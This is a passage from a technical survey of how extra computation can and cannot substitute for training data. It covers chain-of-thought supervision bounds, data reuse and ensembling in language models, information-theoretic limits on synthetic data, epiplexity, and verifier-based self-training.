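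Malach also trained a network without attention on fully written-out calculations to multiply four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of the products exactly right. The experiment is evidence that simple networks can follow written steps, but it doesn't test whether the steps reduce the number of examples needed, because three-quarters of all possible pairs were available for training.

Later work proves similar results for transformers. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, show that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update if it gets the correct label at each step. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the input bits when the transformer uses intermediate steps, and a much weaker bound when it doesn't.

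### How much information the steps contain

Some steps are worth more than others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure their value by asking how often a bad rule would go unnoticed. For a rule whose final answers are wrong with probability above ε, let q be the probability that its chain and answer both match the true ones on a random input. If I is the smallest value of −ln q over all such rules, then a finite class H needs at most

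(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I

full chains. The proof is the finite-class argument with e^(−I) in place of 1 − ε.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and every bad rule produces a different chain on at least half of all inputs. Then I is at least 0.69, and the learner needs about 1/69 as many examples as the bound for final answers. If the steps are unrelated to the answer, I is no larger than it would be without them, so the chain doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. If a step states the whole rule, one example is enough.

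Intermediate labels can also make learning harder. If some rule in the class gives the right answers but none produces the recorded steps, a learner that tries to fit full chains may get no useful guidance. It would do better to discard the steps and learn from the answers alone.

When the rule outputs probabilities and the predictor draws each token at random, a full chain shows only one of many possible paths. Even so, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) proves that learning from final answers takes at most on the order of T/ε times as many examples as learning to a somewhat stricter accuracy from full chains, where ε limits the error in the predicted probabilities. The paper also shows that, if noisy parities are hard to learn, no polynomial-time learner can learn a simple class of random rules from final answers, although one can from full chains.

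### Longer reasoning with the same data

In these results, a learner given full chains gets both more information and a predictor that works in steps. Testing whether longer reasoning replaces data requires separating the effects of the two.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) trains a simplified one-layer transformer to learn a hidden parity from intermediate labels, then removes the steps one after another until the network outputs the parity in a single step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a similar curriculum that gradually replaces the steps with padding. In both cases, the labels helped during training, but the finished predictor doesn't need to write out the steps. The first network, however, has a special activation function that is 0 on even whole numbers and 1 on odd ones, so it could easily compute a parity in one step once it had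 learned which bits to add.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can help a model learn from data that contains only a few fully worked examples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) considers training data for parity in which most examples have short chains of reasoning and a few have long ones. A model that only imitates this mixture needs extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task. If reinforcement learning follows, the model shifts towards longer responses and learns the task, provided that the long chains are not exponentially rare. Extra computation replaces data in this setting, but some examples must still show the steps.

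In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of longer reasoning alone. They fine-tuned a language model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their procedure replaced the stop with the word "Wait", so the model continued. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the share of wrong answers fell from 50% to 43%. The model and its training data were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from computation at prediction time. But the test has only 30 problems, and the difference is two of them, which is too few to estimate how many additional training examples would have produced the same improvement.

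## More computation on a fixed dataset in neural networks

One can use extra computation on a fixed dataset to train a larger network, go through the data more often, or train several networks and combine their predictions. Theorists can prove how much data this saves for small networks learning simple rules, but the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

The theory mostly concerns two-layer networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to that sum. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' results. Training adjusts the weights. The network's width is the number of neurons.

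### Width, data, steps and luck

In a sparse parity problem, the label is the parity of k secret bits out of n. With n = 100 and k = 6, there are about 1.2 billion possible rules, and exhaustive search finds the right one from 37 examples with 99% confidence if the labels have no noise. Gradient descent usually needs far more examples, but the number depends on the network's size and the length of training.

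Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, prove a lower bound that combines these resources. Suppose a network has r parameters and trains for T steps, and each entry of the gradient may be off by up to τ, an accuracy that takes about 1/τ² examples. To find every possible secret with probability above δ, the network needs

rT / (τ²δ) > ½ × (number of possible rules).

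The proof adapts the argument for statistical queries. For n = 100 and k = 6, a network with 1,000 parameters that trains for 100 steps needs about 3,000 examples to succeed half the time, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 parameters, the bound drops to about 300. Training for longer or accepting a lower chance of success also lowers the bound.

Edelman and colleagues also analyse a network that can make these trades, since a lower bound does not show that real networks can. Each neuron starts out connected to s random inputs. A neuron is lucky if its s inputs include all k secret positions. It then has to pick them out from only s candidates instead of n, which takes on the order of s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1). The chance of being lucky is about (s/n)^k, so the network needs on the order of (n/s)^k neurons to contain a lucky one.

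Suppose k = 4 and we reduce s to a fifth of its value. The network then needs 625 times as many neurons but only 1/125 as many examples. Each pass over the data takes 625/125 = 5 times as much computation, and the number of passes stays the same, so five times the computation replaces 99% of the data. However small s is, though, the theorem still requires on the order of n² log n examples. Edelman and colleagues note that truncating the gradients during training would remove the factor n², so the number of examples would grow only as log n.

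Width helps here because training changes what the neurons respond to. If the weights stay close to their starting values, as they do in some very wide networks, learning a sparse parity to low squared error takes on the order of n^k examples, regardless of width or training time.

Edelman and colleagues tested these tradeoffs in about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks learned from fewer examples, succeeded more often and took fewer steps. Sample bounds based on the richness of a class would suggest that wider networks need more examples, since they can represent more rules. When the dataset was barely large enough, training took many more steps, and in some runs the test error fell suddenly, long after the network had fitted the training examples, a delayed improvement known as grokking. In narrower networks,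 adding examples sometimes made success less likely.

Edelman and colleagues also tried 16 real datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets. Wider networks nearly always did better, and some beat carefully tuned random forests, a strong standard method for such data that combines the votes of decision trees. They call these results preliminary.

### Why seeing an example twice can help

Reusing examples does little for plain SGD on convex losses, as Wang and colleagues argued, but in neural networks it can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. The standard problem for studying this is the single-index model, in which each input is a list of n independent, normally distributed numbers and the label y depends only on one weighted sum z of them. The learner must find the weights, which define a hidden direction in n dimensions. With unlimited computation, on the order of n examples are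 enough.

How hard this is for SGD depends on the information exponent, which I will call k because it plays the same role as the number of secret positions in a parity. It is the degree of the lowest Hermite polynomial (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on) that correlates with the label. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when z is normally distributed. If y = z³ − 3z, for example, the label is uncorrelated with z and z² − 1, so k = 3.

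A random direction overlaps with the hidden one by only about 1/√n. On average, the gradient pulls the weights towards the hidden direction with a strength proportional to the (k − 1)th power of the overlap. With n = 1,000 and k = 3, the overlap is about 0.03 and its square is 0.001, so noise from individual examples easily hides the pull. One-pass SGD, which uses each example once, therefore needs about n^(k−1) examples, or a million here. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound of this order for ordinary SGD.

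Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, showed that two steps on the same batch of examples can avoid this problem. The mechanism is easiest to follow for one neuron whose weights start at zero:

1. The first step on an example with input x and label y adds a multiple of y·x to the weights.
2. When the same input comes back, its weighted sum is a multiple of y times the squared length of x, which is about n. The neuron's response to the input now depends strongly on the label.
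3. The second step multiplies y by a function of that response, so the update contains terms such as y²·x and y³·x.

A fresh example's input is nearly perpendicular to the old one, so for n = 1,000 the weighted sum is about 30 times smaller and is unrelated to the new label.

The extra terms matter because a power of the label can correlate with z even when the label itself does not. If y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is 0, but the average of y³·z is 324. The second step therefore moves the weights towards the hidden direction, as if the information exponent were 1.

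Dandi and colleagues checked this with 5,000-dimensional inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. After two steps on the same batch, the weights clearly overlapped with the hidden direction. With a fresh batch at each step, there was no clear overlap, although this used twice as many examples. Neither method worked within a few steps when y was the fourth Hermite polynomial. That function is even, so x and −x always have the same label, and no power of the label correlates with z.

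A network that overlaps with the right direction can still have high test error. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network can reach low test error for every polynomial of z, using on the order of n examples and n steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof applies when the two layers are trained separately and the activation functions are specially chosen. In an experiment with a standard activation function and k = 3, a network trained for 16,384 steps on one batch of on the order of n examples reached low test error, while one-pass SGD learned nothing from on the order of n² examples.

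Reusing examples saves both data and computation here, so it is a better algorithm rather than an exchange of computation for data. One-pass SGD takes a step for each new example, so a method that needs about n steps instead of n^(k−1) also needs fewer examples. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), some one-pass methods achieve the same improvement by changing the loss.

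The same paper points out a puzzle about gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Gradient flow on a fixed dataset reuses every example continuously, yet the best known bounds for it still depend on the information exponent. Dandi and colleagues expect reuse to help gradient flow too, but their proof covers only steps of ordinary size. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves a smaller advantage for full-batch training on a quadratic problem where changing the loss does not help. On this problem, one-pass SGD needs about n log n examples and full-batch gradient descent needs fewer.

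In linear regression, extra computation can replace some training data. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) shows that several passes over N examples can be as good as one pass over several times as many fresh examples, up to a limit that depends on the problem. If the variance of the i-th feature falls as 1/i⁴ and its contribution to the label as 1/i², the limit is about N passes, so 10,000 examples could be as useful as 100 million fresh ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under different assumptions, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that the first few passes are worth almost as much as fresh data, but that the total benefit levels off at a multiple of N that grows only as log N.

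### Repeating text in language models

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next. For example, a loss of 3.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 31. All losses below are measured on text the model did not train on.

Most early large language models trained for one epoch. To measure how much repeating data helps, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters for up to 1,500 epochs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Training on the same text for four epochs was almost as good as training on fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained on 178 billion tokens once.

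They summarised the results in a formula. If a model trains for E epochs on U different tokens, the repeated text is worth as much as

U + 15.4 U (1 − e^(−(E−1)/15.4))

fresh tokens. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original dataset, and 16 epochs are worth 10.6 times. Even with unlimited epochs, the value never exceeds 16.4 times.

Under this formula, extra epochs never raise the loss, but in the experiments they sometimes did. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to 182 runs, after removing most of those in which too many epochs or parameters had made the loss rise. They also tried a formula that allowed for a rise and fitted it to 296 runs, including those in which the loss rose, but it greatly overestimated the value of later epochs. They kept the original formula because, in practice, one can avoid the rise by stopping training earlier or choosing a smaller model. The ceiling of 16.4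 therefore describes training without overfitting, and too many epochs can still make a model worse.

With only 100 million tokens, repeating the data helped well beyond four epochs. The best results came from training with 20–60 times as many parameters and epochs as a standard one-epoch run. This took about 7,000 times the computation and more than halved the loss.

Developers have since become less reluctant to repeat data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that the OLMo-3 language model's developers allowed four to seven passes over each type of text, and that Phi-4's developers found improvements with up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

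### Training with unlimited computation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. They first tried the standard recipe of more epochs and more parameters. For a model with 300 million parameters, the loss fell and then rose as the number of epochs increased. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs. The lowest loss with this recipe was about 3.75.

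The main problem was too little weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, step size and the number of epochs together for each model size, and found that the largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With this tuning, each larger model had a lower loss. The best number of epochs was 8 or 16, so most of the extra computation went into larger models.

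A curve fitted to these results levels off at a loss of 3.43 as a single model gets larger. Kim and colleagues got a lower loss by training several models on the same data, each with a different random initialization and order of examples, and averaging their log-probabilities. With 300-million-parameter models, they estimated that the loss of such an ensemble approaches 3.34 as more models are added, and an ensemble of three was enough to get below 3.43.

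The best settings for ensemble members differed from those for a single model. When each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, the estimated loss for an unlimited number of members fell to 3.27. A single model trained this way had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 at its own best settings. A likely reason for the ensemble's improvement is that the members, though they overfit more, learn different features of the text, so their average benefits from all of them. With unlimited members of unlimited size, the estimated loss was 3.17.

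To express this gain as an amount of data, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to match each loss. It would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17. The saving was similar at all the dataset sizes they tried, and they predict from fitted curves that it will persist on larger ones.

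An ensemble of eight models needs eight times as much computation per prediction as one member. Distillation removes most of this extra computation. Kim and colleagues generated text from the eight members and trained a new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the ensemble's size.

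Even with a single teacher of the same size, a student trained on half original and half generated text reached a loss of 3.44, compared with the teacher's 3.71. A student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07.

The largest reported saving in data came from mathematics text. Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight models, each trained for four epochs, averaged 40.6% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. A single model trained for one pass over all 73 billion tokens, with mostly standard settings, scored 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving.

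Some of that saving did not come from extra computation. Training on the same 4 billion tokens with smaller batches raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5% without repetition or ensembling, and the 73-billion-token run did not include this change. An ensemble of four also beat that run, scoring 40.4%, although its members processed only 64 billion tokens in total. Since the ensemble used less data and less training computation, its higher score suggests that the 73-billion-token run was poorly tuned. The experiment shows that 4 billion tokens can match 73 billion trained with the original recipe, but a better recipe would probably improve the result from the full collection.

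### How far to trust a fitted limit

Nobody has trained an infinitely large model, so the limit of 3.43 comes from extending a curve. Kim and colleagues fitted

loss = A / N^α + E

to models of four sizes, where N is the number of parameters and A, α and E are constants chosen to fit the results. As N grows, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves E, which is the estimated limit.

The fitted α is 1.02, so doubling the size of the model roughly halves the distance between the loss and its limit. On the fitted curve, the loss is about 3.60 at 300 million parameters, 3.51 at 600 million and 3.47 at 1.2 billion. The improvements are 0.09 and 0.04. If they keep halving, all the later ones add up to only about another 0.04, which gives the limit of 3.43.

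The estimate would be wrong if the improvements stopped halving, and four points are too few to test a curve with three adjustable constants. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with different random seeds, the estimated limit moved by at most 0.02, so random variation between runs has little effect on it, but the curve could still have the wrong shape.

The measured models are a better guide than the estimated limits. The largest single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was worth 2.09 times as much data. That is close to the estimated limit of 2.29 times, so the estimate needs little extrapolation. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained, five models of that size, was worth 3.75 times as much data. The estimated limit for ensembles, 5.17 times, relies much more on fitted curves. One set of curves is used to estimate the limit at each model size as members are added, and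 another curve is fitted to those limits to estimate what happens as the members grow. Kim and colleagues advise readers to treat the limits as rough estimates.

### Better settings and more models

Later experiments give another reason for caution about ever larger single models. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens of web text. They compared their method with an earlier recipe that used the same weight decay and step size for all models. The earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 arithmetic operations, and its loss rose with more computation.

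Tuning every large model separately would take a great deal of computation, so Baron and colleagues tuned small ones and fitted formulas to the best settings. In these formulas, the best weight decay rises by about 58% when the number of epochs doubles and by 32% when the number of parameters doubles, and it falls by 45% when the amount of text doubles. The formulas gave nearly optimal settings for a run with 16 times the computation of the largest run used to fit them.

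Better settings lowered the loss, but for single models it still began to rise at a higher level of computation, contrary to the fitted curve's prediction. Baron and colleagues suspect that the curve was extended too far beyond the model sizes and epoch counts they had tested. The loss kept falling only when they added ensembling. Their full method reached a loss of 3.27 with 10^19 operations and less than 3.20 with 10^20.

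They also worked out that adding a second model is a better use of computation than enlarging the first above about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of different tokens. With 100 million tokens, this threshold is about 2 × 10^19 operations, and a third model becomes worthwhile at about 8 × 10^19. Beyond that, most of the extra computation should go into more models. For a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 9 × 10^26 operations, but this is little more than a guess because the largest dataset used to fit the formula had only 400 million tokens.

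*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests another way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the model predicts the next tokens twice, once from the original text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden at random. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to recognise a passage it has memorised. In tests on 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss at every model size, even with strong weight decay. The loss fell by only 0.006 for the smallest model (72 million parameters) and by about 0.03 for the largest (1.4 billion). Xu and colleagues estimate that, on datasets of 200–400 million tokens, using the method is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much data.

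The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that these models benefit more from repeated data than standard autoregressive models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage with the usual weight decay of 0.1. With 257 million parameters, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model had a loss of 3.88.

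With strong weight decay, the loss became 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the autoregressive model. This suggests that most of diffusion's original advantage came from comparing it with an autoregressive model that had too little weight decay. The small difference does not show that the autoregressive model is better, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss.

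### How much computation replaces how much data

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token processed, so the extra computation used in some of these results can be estimated. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best standard model had 600 million parameters and trained for four epochs. The single model with strong weight decay had 1.4 billion parameters and trained for eight epochs, which took about 4.7 times as much computation as the standard model. The ensemble of five such models took about 23 or 47 times as much as the standard model, depending on whether each member trained for 8 or 16 epochs.

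The table compares these figures with the savings in data. Each row has its own baseline, so the rows do not form a single curve.

| Method | Baseline | Training computation | Worth as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 1 epoch | 4 times | 3.7 times the data |
| 16 epochs (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 1 epoch | 16 times | 10.6 times the data |
| Larger model, strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | best standard model | 4.7 times | 2.09 times the data |
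| Five such models (Kim and colleagues) | best standard model | 23–47 times | 3.75 times the data |
| Predicting from masked text as well (Xu and colleagues) | strong weight decay alone | about 2 times | 1.3 times the data |

Extra computation helps most in the first few epochs. Four epochs on the original text take only slightly more computation than one epoch on 3.7 times as much fresh text. The benefit per unit of computation then falls steadily. Going from one large model to an ensemble of five takes 5 to 10 times the computation but raises the value of the data by a factor of only 1.8.

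Distillation takes more computation in training but less in prediction. In total, it took about 54 times the computation used to train the best standard model: about 32 times for training the eight teachers, 20 for training the student, and 2 for generating the text. The student's loss of 3.36 is below the estimated limit for single models, so the standard recipe would need more than 2.29 times the data to match it. The student also has half as many parameters as the best standard model, which roughly halves the computation for each prediction.

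## What computation cannot supply

Repeated epochs and ensembles get more out of a fixed dataset, but when two different rules fit every training example, no amount of computation can show which one is true.

### Rules that fit the same examples

The learner receives the same training set whichever of the two rules, f or g, is true, so it outputs the same predictor (or, if it makes random choices, the same predictors with the same probabilities). Wherever f and g disagree, the predictor is wrong under at least one of them. If they disagree on a fraction p of inputs, its test errors under the two rules add up to at least p, so the larger is at least p/2.

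Suppose a disease depends either on fever or on a cough, and 10% of patients have exactly one of these symptoms. A dataset of ten patients has a 35% chance of including none of these patients. A learner given such a dataset has a test error of at least 5% under one of the two rules. With 100 patients, the chance of getting such a dataset falls to about 0.003%.

A random lookup table is the extreme case. Suppose a coin flip fills each of 1,000 entries with 0 or 1, and each example reveals one entry, chosen at random. Every unseen entry is still a coin flip, so any learner is wrong on half of the unseen entries on average. After m examples, the lowest possible expected test error is

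½ (1 − 1/1,000)^m.

The expected error is 18% after 1,000 examples. Even with unlimited computation, reducing it to 5% takes about 2,300 examples and to 1% about 3,900. The VC lower bound uses the same argument.

Now suppose a short program, a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed, fills the table's million entries instead. As with pseudorandom functions, a learner with unlimited computation can try every seed. About 150 different entries should be enough to rule out every wrong seed, and the learner can then compute the whole table from the right one.

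A fast learner cannot tell the two kinds of table apart. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) analyses efficient models trained on the output of such a generator. If the generator expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits, an ideal model could describe each output in 999,872 fewer bits than a model that treats it as coin flips. But Fortnow proves that if an efficient model does at least as well as the coin-flip model, its distribution is almost exactly that of coin flips. High test error therefore does not show whether a learner lacks examples or computation.

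An experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows both limits. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and its two neighbours' values. A network received a random starting row of 32 cells, with h of them hidden, and had to predict the row four steps later.

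The network's loss, measured in bits per row, stopped falling at h because the h hidden cells were set by coin flips that nothing in the input revealed. The computation needed to reach this loss grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with a network that tries all 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells and discards those that conflict with the part of the later row it has already seen.

### Examples generated by a model

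A learner that runs out of examples can train a model on the ones it has and use the model to generate more. The data processing inequality limits what this can achieve. The mutual information I(W; D) is the average number of bits by which seeing D reduces the uncertainty about W. Let W be the unknown rule, D the training data, and Z anything computed from D, with or without random choices. Then

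I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z together contain about W can be added up in either order:

I(W; D) + I(W; Z | D) = I(W; Z) + I(W; D | Z),

where the bar means "once the other is known". Because Z comes from D alone, it adds nothing once D is known, so the second term on the left is 0. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(W; Z) is at most I(W; D).

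If D contains 500 different entries of the random table, it holds 500 bits about the table. A model trained on D could generate a billion labelled examples, but its labels for the other 500 entries would be guesses. The billion examples would still hold at most 500 bits about the table. They also would not count as new examples in the finite-class formula, which requires labels from the true rule. A learner trained on them would only come to agree with the model, including its mistakes, as in distillation.

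Repeating the process cannot help either, because each new model depends on the true rule only through the previous one. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether replies met a user's requirements, which it had to infer. They trained each new version on the previous version's judgements. The replies stayed the same, but the share the model accepted fell with every round until it rejected nearly all of them.

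Generated examples can still reduce error when the original estimate was noisy. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) divides the error of an estimate made from generated data into sampling noise and error caused by the generator's bias and limited training set. Generating more samples removes only the sampling noise, and in the paper's experiments the total error levelled off as the number of samples grew.

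### Information that a limited learner can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that observer with a set V of predictors that the learner is able to use. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, where p is the probability it gave to the true value. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest value without seeing X. The usable information is

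I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals the mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the input can increase the usable information. Suppose X is a random string of bits, Y is the parity of ten of them, and V contains only logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the bits into a probability. No weighted sum of the bits helps to predict the parity, so the usable information is 0, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If a preprocessing step computes the parity and adds it to the input, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

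Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with RSA. The public key determines the private key, so an observer with unlimited computation learns as much from the encrypted text as from the original. An observer with limited computation learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues describe this gain from decryption as a violation of the data processing inequality. I think *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better, saying that processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any, so the inequality still holds for mutual information.

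In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used videos of two handwritten digits moving according to fixed laws. Because the motion has no randomness, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot be used to recover their order. For V, they chose a type of neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel. These networks predicted a frame better from nearby frames than from distant ones. An algorithm that linked the frames by usable information recovered their order as long as they were fewer than nine frames apart.

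The measure's main weakness is that it depends on V. Xu and colleagues show this with methods that try to remove a person's sex or race from data. On three datasets, the processed data hid the attribute from the type of network used in training, but other types could often still recover it. Finzi and colleagues also object that V limits how long a predictor may run, but the definition doesn't count the time needed to find a good one. A pseudorandom function with its seed built in is a fast predictor, so V may contain it even if no fast learner could find it.

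Preprocessing can help strong predictors as well as weak ones. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) shows that, with a finite training set, reducing the number of dimensions first can improve the accuracy of classifiers that become optimal as the number of training examples grows.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which separates what a limited learner can learn from data from what looks random to it. Consider all programs P that can compute the probability of any possible dataset, and generate datasets with those probabilities, within a time limit T. Choose the program that minimises

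|P| + average of log₂ (1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the dataset X. The first term is the cost of describing the patterns in the data, and the second is the cost of describing the rest. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the remaining cost is the time-bounded entropy.

Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes their distribution. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time programs, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly as much entropy as coin flips of the same length.

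To test epiplexity, researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell automaton 48 steps after its starting row. They used 100 million tokens for each of three automaton rules and estimated epiplexity from the training runs. A simple version of the estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is large when a model keeps improving for a long time.

| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Entropy |
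|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the loss fell quickly to its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | the loss did not fall | low | high |
| 54 | the loss fell slowly and kept falling | high | medium |

The programs that generated the three datasets were equally short and used the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced data with a lot for the models to learn, such as patterns that move along the row and collide.

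The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games that listed either the moves first or the final position first. The two formats contain the same information, but working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had started with the position-first format judged which side was ahead more accurately than models that had started with the other format, and were about equally good at chess puzzles.

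Epiplexity does not measure whether the patterns a model learns are useful for a given task. A model can learn a great deal from rule 54 without learning anything about the entries of a random table. The estimates also depend on how well the researchers tune the training runs, and the simpler estimation method does not give a rigorous bound. Epiplexity is hard to use directly as a training goal because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, its estimators do not provide a per-batch signal that takes little compute. Theoretical guarantees are also weak so far. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of its length, which is very slow.

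### When the learner already has a rule or a checker

Computation can produce new, correctly labelled examples if the learner has a program that computes the labels. The best-known case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess from 44 million games against itself and no human games. Before each move, it searched ahead using a neural network. It then trained the network to predict which moves the search had selected and who won.

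The rules of chess gave AlphaZero the legal moves and the result of every game. They fit into a program of a few thousand characters, yet they determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computation could work out perfect play without examples. The 44 million games AlphaZero played against itself added no information about chess beyond the rules and its own random choices. Training on those games turned the rules into a form the network could use, which Finzi and colleagues note takes up megabytes of weights. If the rules had not specified who won, playing more games would not have supplied that information.

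Formal proofs work in a similar way. A program can check a proof in a formal language line by line, so a language model can write many attempts and the checker can label each one. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a prover this way. The prover attempts a problem and keeps revising its latest failed proof until the checker accepts one or the budget runs out. Successful revisions become training examples for correcting proofs, and problems solved on the first attempt become examples for writing them. The prover's mistakes change as it improves, so each round of training uses its current ones.

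Li and colleagues count the checker's verdicts as a second source of information, S. The limit for a model that trains on both is then

I(W; D, S) = I(W; D) + I(W; S | D),

and the last term is the checker's contribution. One verdict contributes little if success is rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct. A million attempts yield about 1,000 valid proofs, but each verdict contributes at most 0.0114 bits on average, or 11,400 bits in total. If half the attempts were correct, the verdicts could contribute up to a million bits. However many attempts the model makes, the total cannot exceed the length of the checker's program, because the program determines every verdict.

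This also explains why the random table has no similar shortcut. A program that could check guesses about the table's 1,000 entries would have to contain all 1,000 bits, and somebody would have to collect them first. A proof checker, by contrast, has a fixed length but works for infinitely many theorems. It can only check that a proof proves the formal statement, though, not that the statement expresses what its author meant.

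A checker also has to apply the same standard every time. The judge that grew stricter every round had no fixed requirements to compare the replies with, so its verdicts were only more output from the model.

### Synthetic text from a small corpus

Ordinary text has no checker, but a language model can rewrite a small collection of documents in many ways. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* with 200 million tokens of web text from 164,000 documents. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. They trained models with 300 million parameters and tuned the number of epochs, the weight decay and the share of synthetic text.

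The lowest loss on new web text fell from 3.55 without the rewritten text to 3.41 with 32 versions of each document, an improvement that would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much real text. The loss had almost stopped falling by then, and Kim and colleagues expect little from further versions. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text was equivalent to having 1.64 times as much real text. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting generated reasoning between them was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much. The gains from these two methods showed less sign of levelling off.

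The main complication is that some of the gain may come from what Llama already knew, since Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the experiment allowed. Kim and colleagues argue that Llama's knowledge is not the whole explanation, because a student model five times as large gained more from the rewritten text, although it had less to learn from Llama. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) supports their argument. It found that, for most rewriting prompts, using a generator with more than a billion parameters added almost nothing. I find this persuasive evidence that rewriting doesn't need a very knowledgeable generator, but it doesn't show that a generator trained on only 200 million tokens could do it.

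Distilled text from a model trained on the same 200 million tokens helped single students, but Kim and colleagues found that it did not help a large ensemble. The estimated limit was 3.32 for ensembles trained on this text and 3.31 for ordinary ensembles. Text rewritten by Llama lowered the limit by at least 0.12.

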